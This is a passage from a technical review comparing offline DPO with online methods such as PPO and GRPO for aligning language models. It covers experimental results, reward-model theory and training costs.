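The last filter removed the pairs that taught the model which of two safe answers was more useful. Pairs of similar answers can therefore carry information a developer needs, even if they also cause displacement. For this reason, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding them. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and trains on pairs in order of difficulty. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, MixDPO did better than DPO with an SFT term and than DPO-Positive, a variant designed to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling.

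## What experiments show: fixed pairs against fresh samples

The theory gives reasons to expect fresh samples to help, but it doesn't establish how much they help on real tasks or whether DPO needs anything else to match PPO. Researchers have been running experiments on both questions since 2024. Replacing ordinary DPO with PPO changes the algorithm, the source of the answers, and the training signal, which becomes a reward model's scores instead of the labels.

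### PPO against DPO on the same labels

The early experiments made all three changes at once. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 170,000 human comparisons of an AI assistant's answers. They scored the trained models' answers with a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. The SFT model scored 0.53, DPO 0.61 and PPO 0.72. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's in 42% of direct comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in the rest.

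The difference was larger on the safety data. There, 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe, and its helpfulness score was −4.19. PPO, starting from the same model, gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and had a helpfulness score of 1.69.

A broader test found a much smaller advantage. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8. They then changed one component at a time:

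| Component changed | From | To | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data (with DPO) | worst of 14 datasets | best of 14 datasets | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm (on the best dataset) | DPO | PPO | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Reward model (with PPO) | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Prompts (with PPO and the larger reward model) | general | general, maths and coding | 62.8 → 62.4 |

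The choice of data mattered most, partly because some datasets made the model worse. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one set of votes and 58.1 with another. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. When Ivison and colleagues chose the better answer by averaging separate ratings for different qualities, the model scored 61.0, slightly higher than the 60.3 it scored when they used a single overall rating.

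PPO beat DPO on each of five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step without being shown how, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

A better reward model didn't reliably produce a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues used two reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the larger one raised the average score by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. But the policies trained on them with PPO were only 0.6 points apart, and most of that gap came from one maths test. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained on the improved model scored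 slightly lower than the one trained on the original.

PPO can also use prompts that nobody has labelled. Training on prompts from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46% to 62%. The extra prompts helped with this single target but did not improve general ability, as the last row of the table shows. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with the larger reward model scored 65.8, but adding maths and coding prompts cut PPO's score to 58.9.

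### Changing only the source of the answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of sampling. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, then used it in place of people to relabel the original pairs and evaluate the trained policies. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples from the policy, so the online runs had no extra information about the simulated preferences.

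Online training still reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it usually did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Better tuning of the online runs can't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs.

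One possible explanation was that the online runs benefited from a wider variety of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than using the fixed dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

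Training on much better answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in every pair came from a finished online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Taking at least one answer in each pair from the SFT model itself helped more. The coverage argument doesn't fully explain these results, because it concerns only which answers a dataset contains. When an answer appears in training also matters, probably because a comparison is most useful while the policy is still likely to write similar answers.

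The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked them no better than chance but wrote better answers. Increasing policy size, up to 11 billion parameters, slowly narrowed the gap between offline and online training but didn't close it. A gap also remained on most datasets when the policies were trained with plain SFT on the winning answer of each pair, though with this loss the shuffled online data did about as well as online training.

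Fresh samples matter more on some tasks than others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. They varied how often PPO and two other online methods drew new samples. When the best answers were much shorter than the model's usual ones, frequent sampling generally led to faster learning and a better policy. When the best length was close to the average, how often they sampled made almost no difference.

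A simple calculation shows why. If one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is excellent, a fixed set of 60,000 answers contains about 60 excellent ones. Once training has raised the share to one in ten, a new set of the same size contains about 6,000. If half of the starting model's answers had been excellent, the fixed set would have been enough.

Tajwar and colleagues expected ordinary chat data to resemble the harder case, because people tend to prefer longer answers than models usually write. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher samples produced higher rewards. They also found that DPO improved models more than SFT on the preferred answers alone, so rejected answers are useful even in a fixed dataset.

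### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the samples more finely while keeping the source of the labels the same. All their runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, this model wrote all the answers before training began. In the other DPO runs, an updated copy took over the writing every 100, 10, 5 or 1 training steps. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

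Separate models produced the maths and chat results below. Math500 is a set of competition problems. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests and, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to compare answers.

| Training | Steps between updates of the writer | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
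| DPO | no updates | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths tasks, updating the model that generates the samples every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Samples evidently don't have to come from the latest version of the model, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about light shuffling. Chat training was unstable at 100 steps, but that run had only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps.

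The offline pairs in this experiment came from the starting model, so they matched the policy at first. Their disadvantage appeared as the policy moved away from them. Lanchantin and colleagues also added an SFT term, one of the repairs for likelihood displacement, to the loss in their online and semi-online maths runs. It made no difference, which they attribute to the preferred answers not having lost much probability without it.

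*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO on HH-RLHF. As DPO's policy moved away from the reference policy, it kept getting better at ranking pairs it hadn't seen, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested. At small KL divergences, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence, whereas Tang and colleagues had generally found online training ahead.

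Offline DPO may do better early in training because it learns from the human labels directly, without a reward model's errors. He and colleagues interpret their result this way, although their comparison changed the algorithm and the training signal as well as the samples. They propose keeping the DPO loss on the human pairs and adding an update from fresh samples. Apart from a constant weight, the extra update is

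$$(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The number $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward, which takes the place of a reward model, and $\beta_2$ scales a KL penalty. The update reinforces sampled answers that training has already made more likely if $\beta_1$ is larger, and discourages them if $\beta_2$ is larger, as HyPO's penalty does. He et al. report that the combined method outperformed DPO, PPO and GRPO on several benchmarks.

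### Whether DPO on fresh samples matches PPO and GRPO

The last two rows of the table above compare the algorithms under the same sampling method. DPO and GRPO both trained on answers from the current model and used the same source of scores. On Math500 the difference was 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. On chat, DPO led by 8 points on one benchmark and GRPO by 4 on the other. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that used every correct and incorrect answer instead of one pair, and a loss that combined it with GRPO's. Neither changed the maths results much.

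Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO on fresh samples beat PPO on the length tasks where the best answers were rare, and tied with it where they were common. They caution that this wouldn't always happen. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on chat prompts with on-policy DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model for all three. GRPO gave the best overall results. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO, requiring it to reason before answering raised its average over three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0.

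Xu and colleagues' results favour PPO more. They tested a version of DPO that sampled new answers in rounds and labelled them with a reward model. On HH-RLHF it scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for ordinary DPO and 0.72 for PPO, so resampling closed about 60% of the gap between them. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, it won 28% against PPO and lost 36%. On the safety data, four rounds brought the share of safe answers to 99.9%, but the helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

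The gap was widest on programming problems, where automatic tests supplied the reward. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts. The CodeContests column gives the share solved when the model could submit ten of the 1,000 programs it wrote for each problem.

| Training | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 15.2% |
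| DPO on fixed pairs | – | 0.0% |
| DPO in rounds | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

DPO trained on fixed pairs ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. Even when trained in rounds, DPO did worse than the SFT model it started from. PPO's advantage depended on model size, though. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% on APPS, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

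These results are hard to reconcile with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the two approaches are equal on maths, where answers can also be checked automatically. One likely reason is that the preferred answers came from different sources. On many APPS problems the model produced no correct program, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Their version of DPO was therefore partly offline on the hardest problems. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, so both answers in every pair came from the model. The earlier experiment on abstaining falls between these results, since fresh pairs closed most but not all of DPO's gap to GRPO.

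Fresh samples seem to account for most of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on chat tasks. The remaining difference is fairly small, and which algorithm does better varies. The case for a policy gradient is stronger on hard problems with automatic checks, but the best evidence for it comes from a comparison in which DPO had worse data.

### Research agents trained offline

Fresh samples cost more when the model is an agent that has to search the web before it can answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 8B with SFT on 33,000 worked examples of web research, then with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The SFT model wrote the answers in those pairs, and a stronger language model scored them.

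They compared their agent with published systems, including WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. The questions in the six benchmarks usually take many steps of searching and reasoning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer, with online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
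| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, so offline training can produce a competitive small agent. But the two systems learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. OffSeeker already had most of its final performance after SFT, and DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

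Zhou and colleagues also list scores for two other agents before and after reinforcement learning. WebSailor-V2, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English one. DeepDive, with 9 billion, went from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese version and from 5.6 to 6.3 on the English one. Online training can evidently add a great deal for some agents and almost nothing for others. The baseline for both agents is SFT alone, so DPO might have produced part of WebSailor-V2's gain.

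### Checkable tasks and human preferences

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether training on tasks with checkable answers, such as research questions, maths and code, carries over to chat. They trained the same model with online DPO on maths only, chat only, or both, and used GPT-4o to judge the chat results.

| Training prompts | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
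| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on maths improved chat a little, but training on chat made the model much worse at maths. Training on both together kept nearly all the gains from each. In sequential training, the order mattered. A model trained on maths and then chat scored 33.3 on Math500, whereas one trained on chat and then maths scored 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval.

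Bhaskar and colleagues found the same separation among published models. They trained their own models on ordinary user requests with a reward model. Open models of similar size that had learned to reason mainly on maths scored 10 to 25 points lower than these on chat and creative writing.

### What developers do

Developers rarely use a single method. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds. In each round, people compared answers from recent versions of the model. Engineers trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to select the best samples for SFT, and then ran DPO, mostly on the newest pairs. Meta also tried PPO but reported that DPO took less computation at that scale and produced models that followed instructions better. Because most of the pairs came from recent versions of the model, Llama 3 is evidence for repeated DPO on new pairs, not for DPO on an old dataset.

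The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The DPO data included answers from Tülu's own SFT model. The institute used the same three stages for OLMo 3 (2025), but relied heavily on pairs in which a strong outside model wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one. For both models, the institute used supervised learning for preferences and kept the policy gradient mainly for tasks with automatic checks. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, DeepSeek instead trained R1 with GRPO both on tasks with automatic checks and on tasks without them.

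By 2026, mixed pipelines had become standard. Zhao and colleagues describe recent systems as combining offline supervision, preference optimisation, online reinforcement learning and later training on a teacher model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues list eight other systems used for web research. Six of them, including Kimi K2 and Tongyi DeepResearch, were trained offline first and then online, one was trained only offline, and one only online.

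These recipes show what developers found practical given their costs, staff, existing software and results, not that each stage was necessary. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 7,000 prompts, without SFT. The resulting model averaged 15.6 on chat benchmarks, compared with 10.1 for Meta's chat version, for which Meta had used more than 25 million examples. But Meta's version was better at factual questions and at following precise instructions, and it had to serve many more purposes.

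### Costs in computation and tuning

Ordinary DPO needs the least compute because it generates nothing during training. Using fresh samples removes much of that advantage, whichever loss the engineer uses. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and another 8 for generating answers, or 16 when they trained on both tasks together. DPO still needs only two answers per prompt in each training step, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger group. Less frequent updates to the model that generates answers also save time, because many machines can work in parallel without waiting for the latest version.

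Training agents on fresh samples also means paying for outside services. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on web searches to run 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, or roughly a day in total. They estimate that searches cost more than $2,900 for the full training of WebExplorer, more than $4,300 for DeepDive, and nothing for their own method. Their estimate of zero excludes the searches needed to collect the training examples, though other researchers can now reuse those examples for free.

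Few studies compare methods using equal amounts of computation. Ivison and colleagues note that PPO takes much more computation than DPO but didn't measure the difference. Tang and colleagues matched runs by KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved, not how much computation that took. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on improving the preference data, because the data mattered much more than the algorithm in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

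PPO also has a reputation for being hard to tune, and Xu and colleagues measured how much the settings matter. They first put the advantages in each batch on a common scale, then added larger batches, and finally let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one.

| Training | Dialogue reward (Llama 2 7B) | APPS, introductory (Code Llama 34B) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
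| With scaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| Also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| Also with a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On dialogue, even basic PPO beat both versions of DPO. On code, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many problems as the SFT model and lost to DPO in rounds, which scored 34.2%. A researcher who tested only the basic settings on code would have concluded that DPO was the better algorithm.

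DPO can also run into problems when trained on fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, and reduced this by changing an optimiser setting. In maths training, answers could also collapse to a very short length if the reference policy stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues put far more work into tuning PPO than DPO, so some of PPO's lead in their study may come from the extra tuning.

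### Judges, length and scale

Language models or reward models judged nearly all the chat results in this section. This favours methods that train against a similar model, and online training gives a policy many chances to learn what such a model rewards. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, answers grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. They chose their final models by length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2.0 applies its own length correction, but a judge might also reward other habits that these steps don't correct.

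Some of the gains are large enough to call for caution. An 8-billion-parameter model whose win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rises from 27% to 83% after training on 1,000 prompts has probably learned a good deal about the style that judges like. Bhaskar and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model from early 2025. But on a newer version of Arena-Hard, which has more maths and coding, it scored 22.9 and Claude scored 39.3.

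Repeated training can make this worse. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained repeatedly on one AI annotator's judgements overfitted to that annotator or degenerated. Tang and colleagues' design avoids some of the difficulty, since their judge also defined the preferences the policies were supposed to learn. But their results measure agreement with a model and provide little evidence about whether people would notice the difference.

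The controlled comparisons also used small models, mostly between 1 and 13 billion parameters, with 34 billion the largest. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between offline and online training narrowed as policies got larger, while Xu and colleagues found that PPO's advantage on code grew with model size. It isn't safe to assume that either trend continues in models many times larger.

In all these controlled experiments, a reward model, another language model or an automatic check, rather than people, labelled the fresh samples. These labellers had often been trained on the same labels that offline DPO used. The experiments therefore measure what fresh answers add when the human judgements stay fixed. Meta's repeated rounds with Llama 3 also added new human judgements, but there was no matched run on old pairs, so we can't tell how much those judgements contributed.

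## Why a separate reward model may help without adding information

Online training usually beats training on a fixed set of pairs, even though the reward model it uses is fitted to the same human labels and so adds no information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same policy. They then ran experiments to find out why this doesn't happen in practice.

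### Two routes to the same policy

Any language model can score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Swamy and colleagues call a model used this way a local reward model, because it builds the score token by token. The usual reward model is global, meaning it scores the whole answer at once. Their main theorem assumes that local and global models can express the same scoring functions and that training finds the optimum.

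In the simplest version there is no reference policy, and the reinforcement learning stage rewards randomness instead of penalising distance. Offline training fits a local reward model to the pairs, and RLHF fits a global one with the same loss. Both are choosing from the same functions, so both fits give the same scores $\hat r$. These scores are the log-probabilities of some policy $\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy that matches the exponentiated scores, which is $\hat\pi$ again:

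$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference policy, if the network can represent the ideal policies. Neither theorem depends on the number of labels or on how well the pairs cover the possible answers. When poor coverage leaves several solutions, the theorems match the two methods' sets of solutions but don't determine which solution a training run will find.

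Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In one version of SPIN, the fresh samples contribute zero on average, so the expected update is the same as in plain SFT.

### A controlled test

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so a difference between PPO and DPO couldn't affect the result. Offline DPO and the reward model started from the same SFT model and used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

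For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The researchers did this only once for the whole set of posts, so "online" here means a single round of fresh samples.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO after the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved the offline-trained model, and helped more than a second offline pass over the human pairs. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller shares of the labels, online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead in win rate. Bias in GPT-4o's judgments can't explain all of this advantage, because online training also did better on the objective both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines fit to the human labels with closeness to the reference policy.

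### Rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model labelling those samples learned only from the old preference pairs, and that with unlimited computation one could find the best policy for that reward model without sampling. Computation is limited in practice, so sampling may still help.

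Regularisation is another possible explanation, since DPO on fixed pairs has little control over answers outside the dataset. But Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples closes only part of the gap, and that SimPO works well with no reference policy. Their own offline and online runs also used the same form of regularisation. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss acts only on the answers in its pairs, and in the online runs those were answers the policy was likely to write.

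Fresh samples might also make a good policy easier to find, just as filling in extra squares makes a sudoku easier even if the original squares already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of reward-labelled pairs by adding posts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons, which included summaries from many models, with a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model, which counts against this explanation. But online DPO that started from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, so some of the original gap may have come from other models' summaries in the fixed pairs.

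The last candidate explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared a global reward model, a local one and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the global model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. They ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Global reward models are evidently better on familiar answers too, and it is unclear why, since all three had the same labels and starting model.

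### Simple judges and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation relies on the generation-verification gap, which exists when judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. For example, finding a route through a maze requires choosing the right turn at every junction, but checking the route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of labels. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under that rule, so the whole procedure considers only policies that are optimal under some simple rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but aren't optimal under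 any simple rule.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, again under ideal conditions, offline training would match RLHF if it could search only this smaller set of policies. The only practical way they know to restrict the search is to learn a simple reward model and then optimise against it.

This explanation is consistent with the theorem that rewards and policies are interchangeable, because converting a reward into a policy is much harder than the reverse. A policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect every way the answer might continue.

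Suppose a judge gives 2 points to any answer about red leaves that mentions chlorophyll and 0 to the rest, with $\beta=1$. The reference policy mentions chlorophyll in 50% of the answers that it begins with "In autumn", and in 5% of those that it begins with "The cold". The best policy weights each opening by the average of $e^{r}$ over its continuations:

$$\text{In autumn: } 0.5\,e^{2}+0.5\approx 4.19\qquad\qquad \text{The cold: } 0.05\,e^{2}+0.95\approx 1.32$$

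The odds of "In autumn" against "The cold" therefore rise by a factor of 3.2. The judge needs only one rule, while the policy needs a factor like this for every possible opening and every later token. These factors depend on what the reference policy tends to write as well as on the rule.

Some evidence indicates that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

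The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They cut the task to two-word summaries, which leaves very little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would have to store the reference for every post, and a model that had stored them could simply copy them out. Online DPO gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

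Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset can cover most of the good ones, and the coverage argument would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, learning the reference summary for one post reveals little about the reference for the next, so a reward model could learn little that would help the policy on other posts. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against the hypothesis than against the other explanations. They also expect the gap to close if there are enough labels to determine the policy directly, and to grow on tasks that need longer planning, but their experiments didn't test either case.

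### When learning the reward first needs fewer labels

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this kind of advantage can exist, and find conditions that reverse it. They first assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and examine what happens when a network isn't flexible enough to represent its target.

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network can't |
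|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| **Reward model can't** | DPO does at least as well | Either can win |

In the top right case, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the policy network can represent. DPO fits the policy to the preference labels, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest reward. In the bottom left case, the reward model introduces an error that DPO avoids by learning from the labels directly. If neither network can represent its target exactly, but both can express the same scoring functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

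Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, by freezing some of its layers. RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was half frozen. DPO did better when the whole policy could be trained but only the final layers of the reward model could. The experiments are small, but they show that a separate reward model helps only if it is good enough.

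With limited labels, Shi and colleagues find an advantage for RLHF even when both networks can represent their targets. Suppose an answer has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ of them affect people's preferences. With $n$ labelled pairs, the squared error in the learned reward shrinks at roughly these rates:

$$\text{DPO: }\ \frac{d}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{reward model: }\ \frac{k\log d}{n}$$

If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many labels as a separate reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, which is within that range, the ratio falls to about 3.

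DPO can't exploit the sparsity because its target isn't sparse. As in the chlorophyll example, the right probability for an early token depends on everything that might follow it, so it can depend on all the features of the reference policy's continuations even when the reward depends on only a few.

The proof covers a constructed task with two-token answers, and the reward model's rate requires a search for the few features that matter, which generally takes too much computation. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can't beat its own rate, but only for $n$ of at least about $d^2$, where the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and a million labels, the faster method's guarantee is about 0.008, against 0.001 for DPO. The theorem shows that a large advantage is possible, but not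 that ordinary reward model training achieves it. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model pulled ahead of DPO's implicit reward as labels became scarcer.

### Judging by meaning or by wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason for the weakness of DPO's implicit reward. They compare it with an ordinary explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer. The implicit model usually ranks new answers less accurately, even when both have the same starting model, data and loss.

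Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO-trained model can learn to judge answers without learning to write correct ones, even though raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it. The model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising its total probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=1$, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a model that judges perfectly could still give one fewer than three times in a billion. This weakens the case for blaming the generation-verification gap when DPO does worse than a separate reward model.

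They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. It is easy to check such a route but hard to find one. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. But it never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

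Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in ranking accuracy to implicit rewards' greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the answer, which largely reflects the answer's meaning. Training on a pair therefore also raises the scores of other answers that mean much the same as the preferred one. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others. If the preferred answer says that chlorophyll "fades", training makes "fades" more likely at that point and can make "disappears" less likely, so an equally good answer may lose reward. This shift in probability between tokens also contributes to likelihood displacement.

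In a simple test, researchers trained small models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had led the implicit models to favor paraphrases that disagreed.

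The differences were smaller on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a collection of preference pairs for maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
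| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. But after training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain this result. Their theory also relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that hidden states don't change during training, although they dropped these in the experiments.

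Razin and colleagues' findings weaken one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments, which took the lower accuracy of local reward models as a sign that they were learning something more complicated. Sensitivity to wording would lower their accuracy even if what they learned were no more complicated. Razin and colleagues ruled out a generation-verification gap only as an explanation for ranking accuracy, and they accept that it may still explain why DPO-trained models write worse answers.

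Both accounts could be right, and in both a reward model is useful without adding human information. If an explicit reward model can identify good answers in unfamiliar wording, its scores on the policy's new samples let the policy learn from wording that never appeared in the labelled pairs.

### The cost of optimising a learned score

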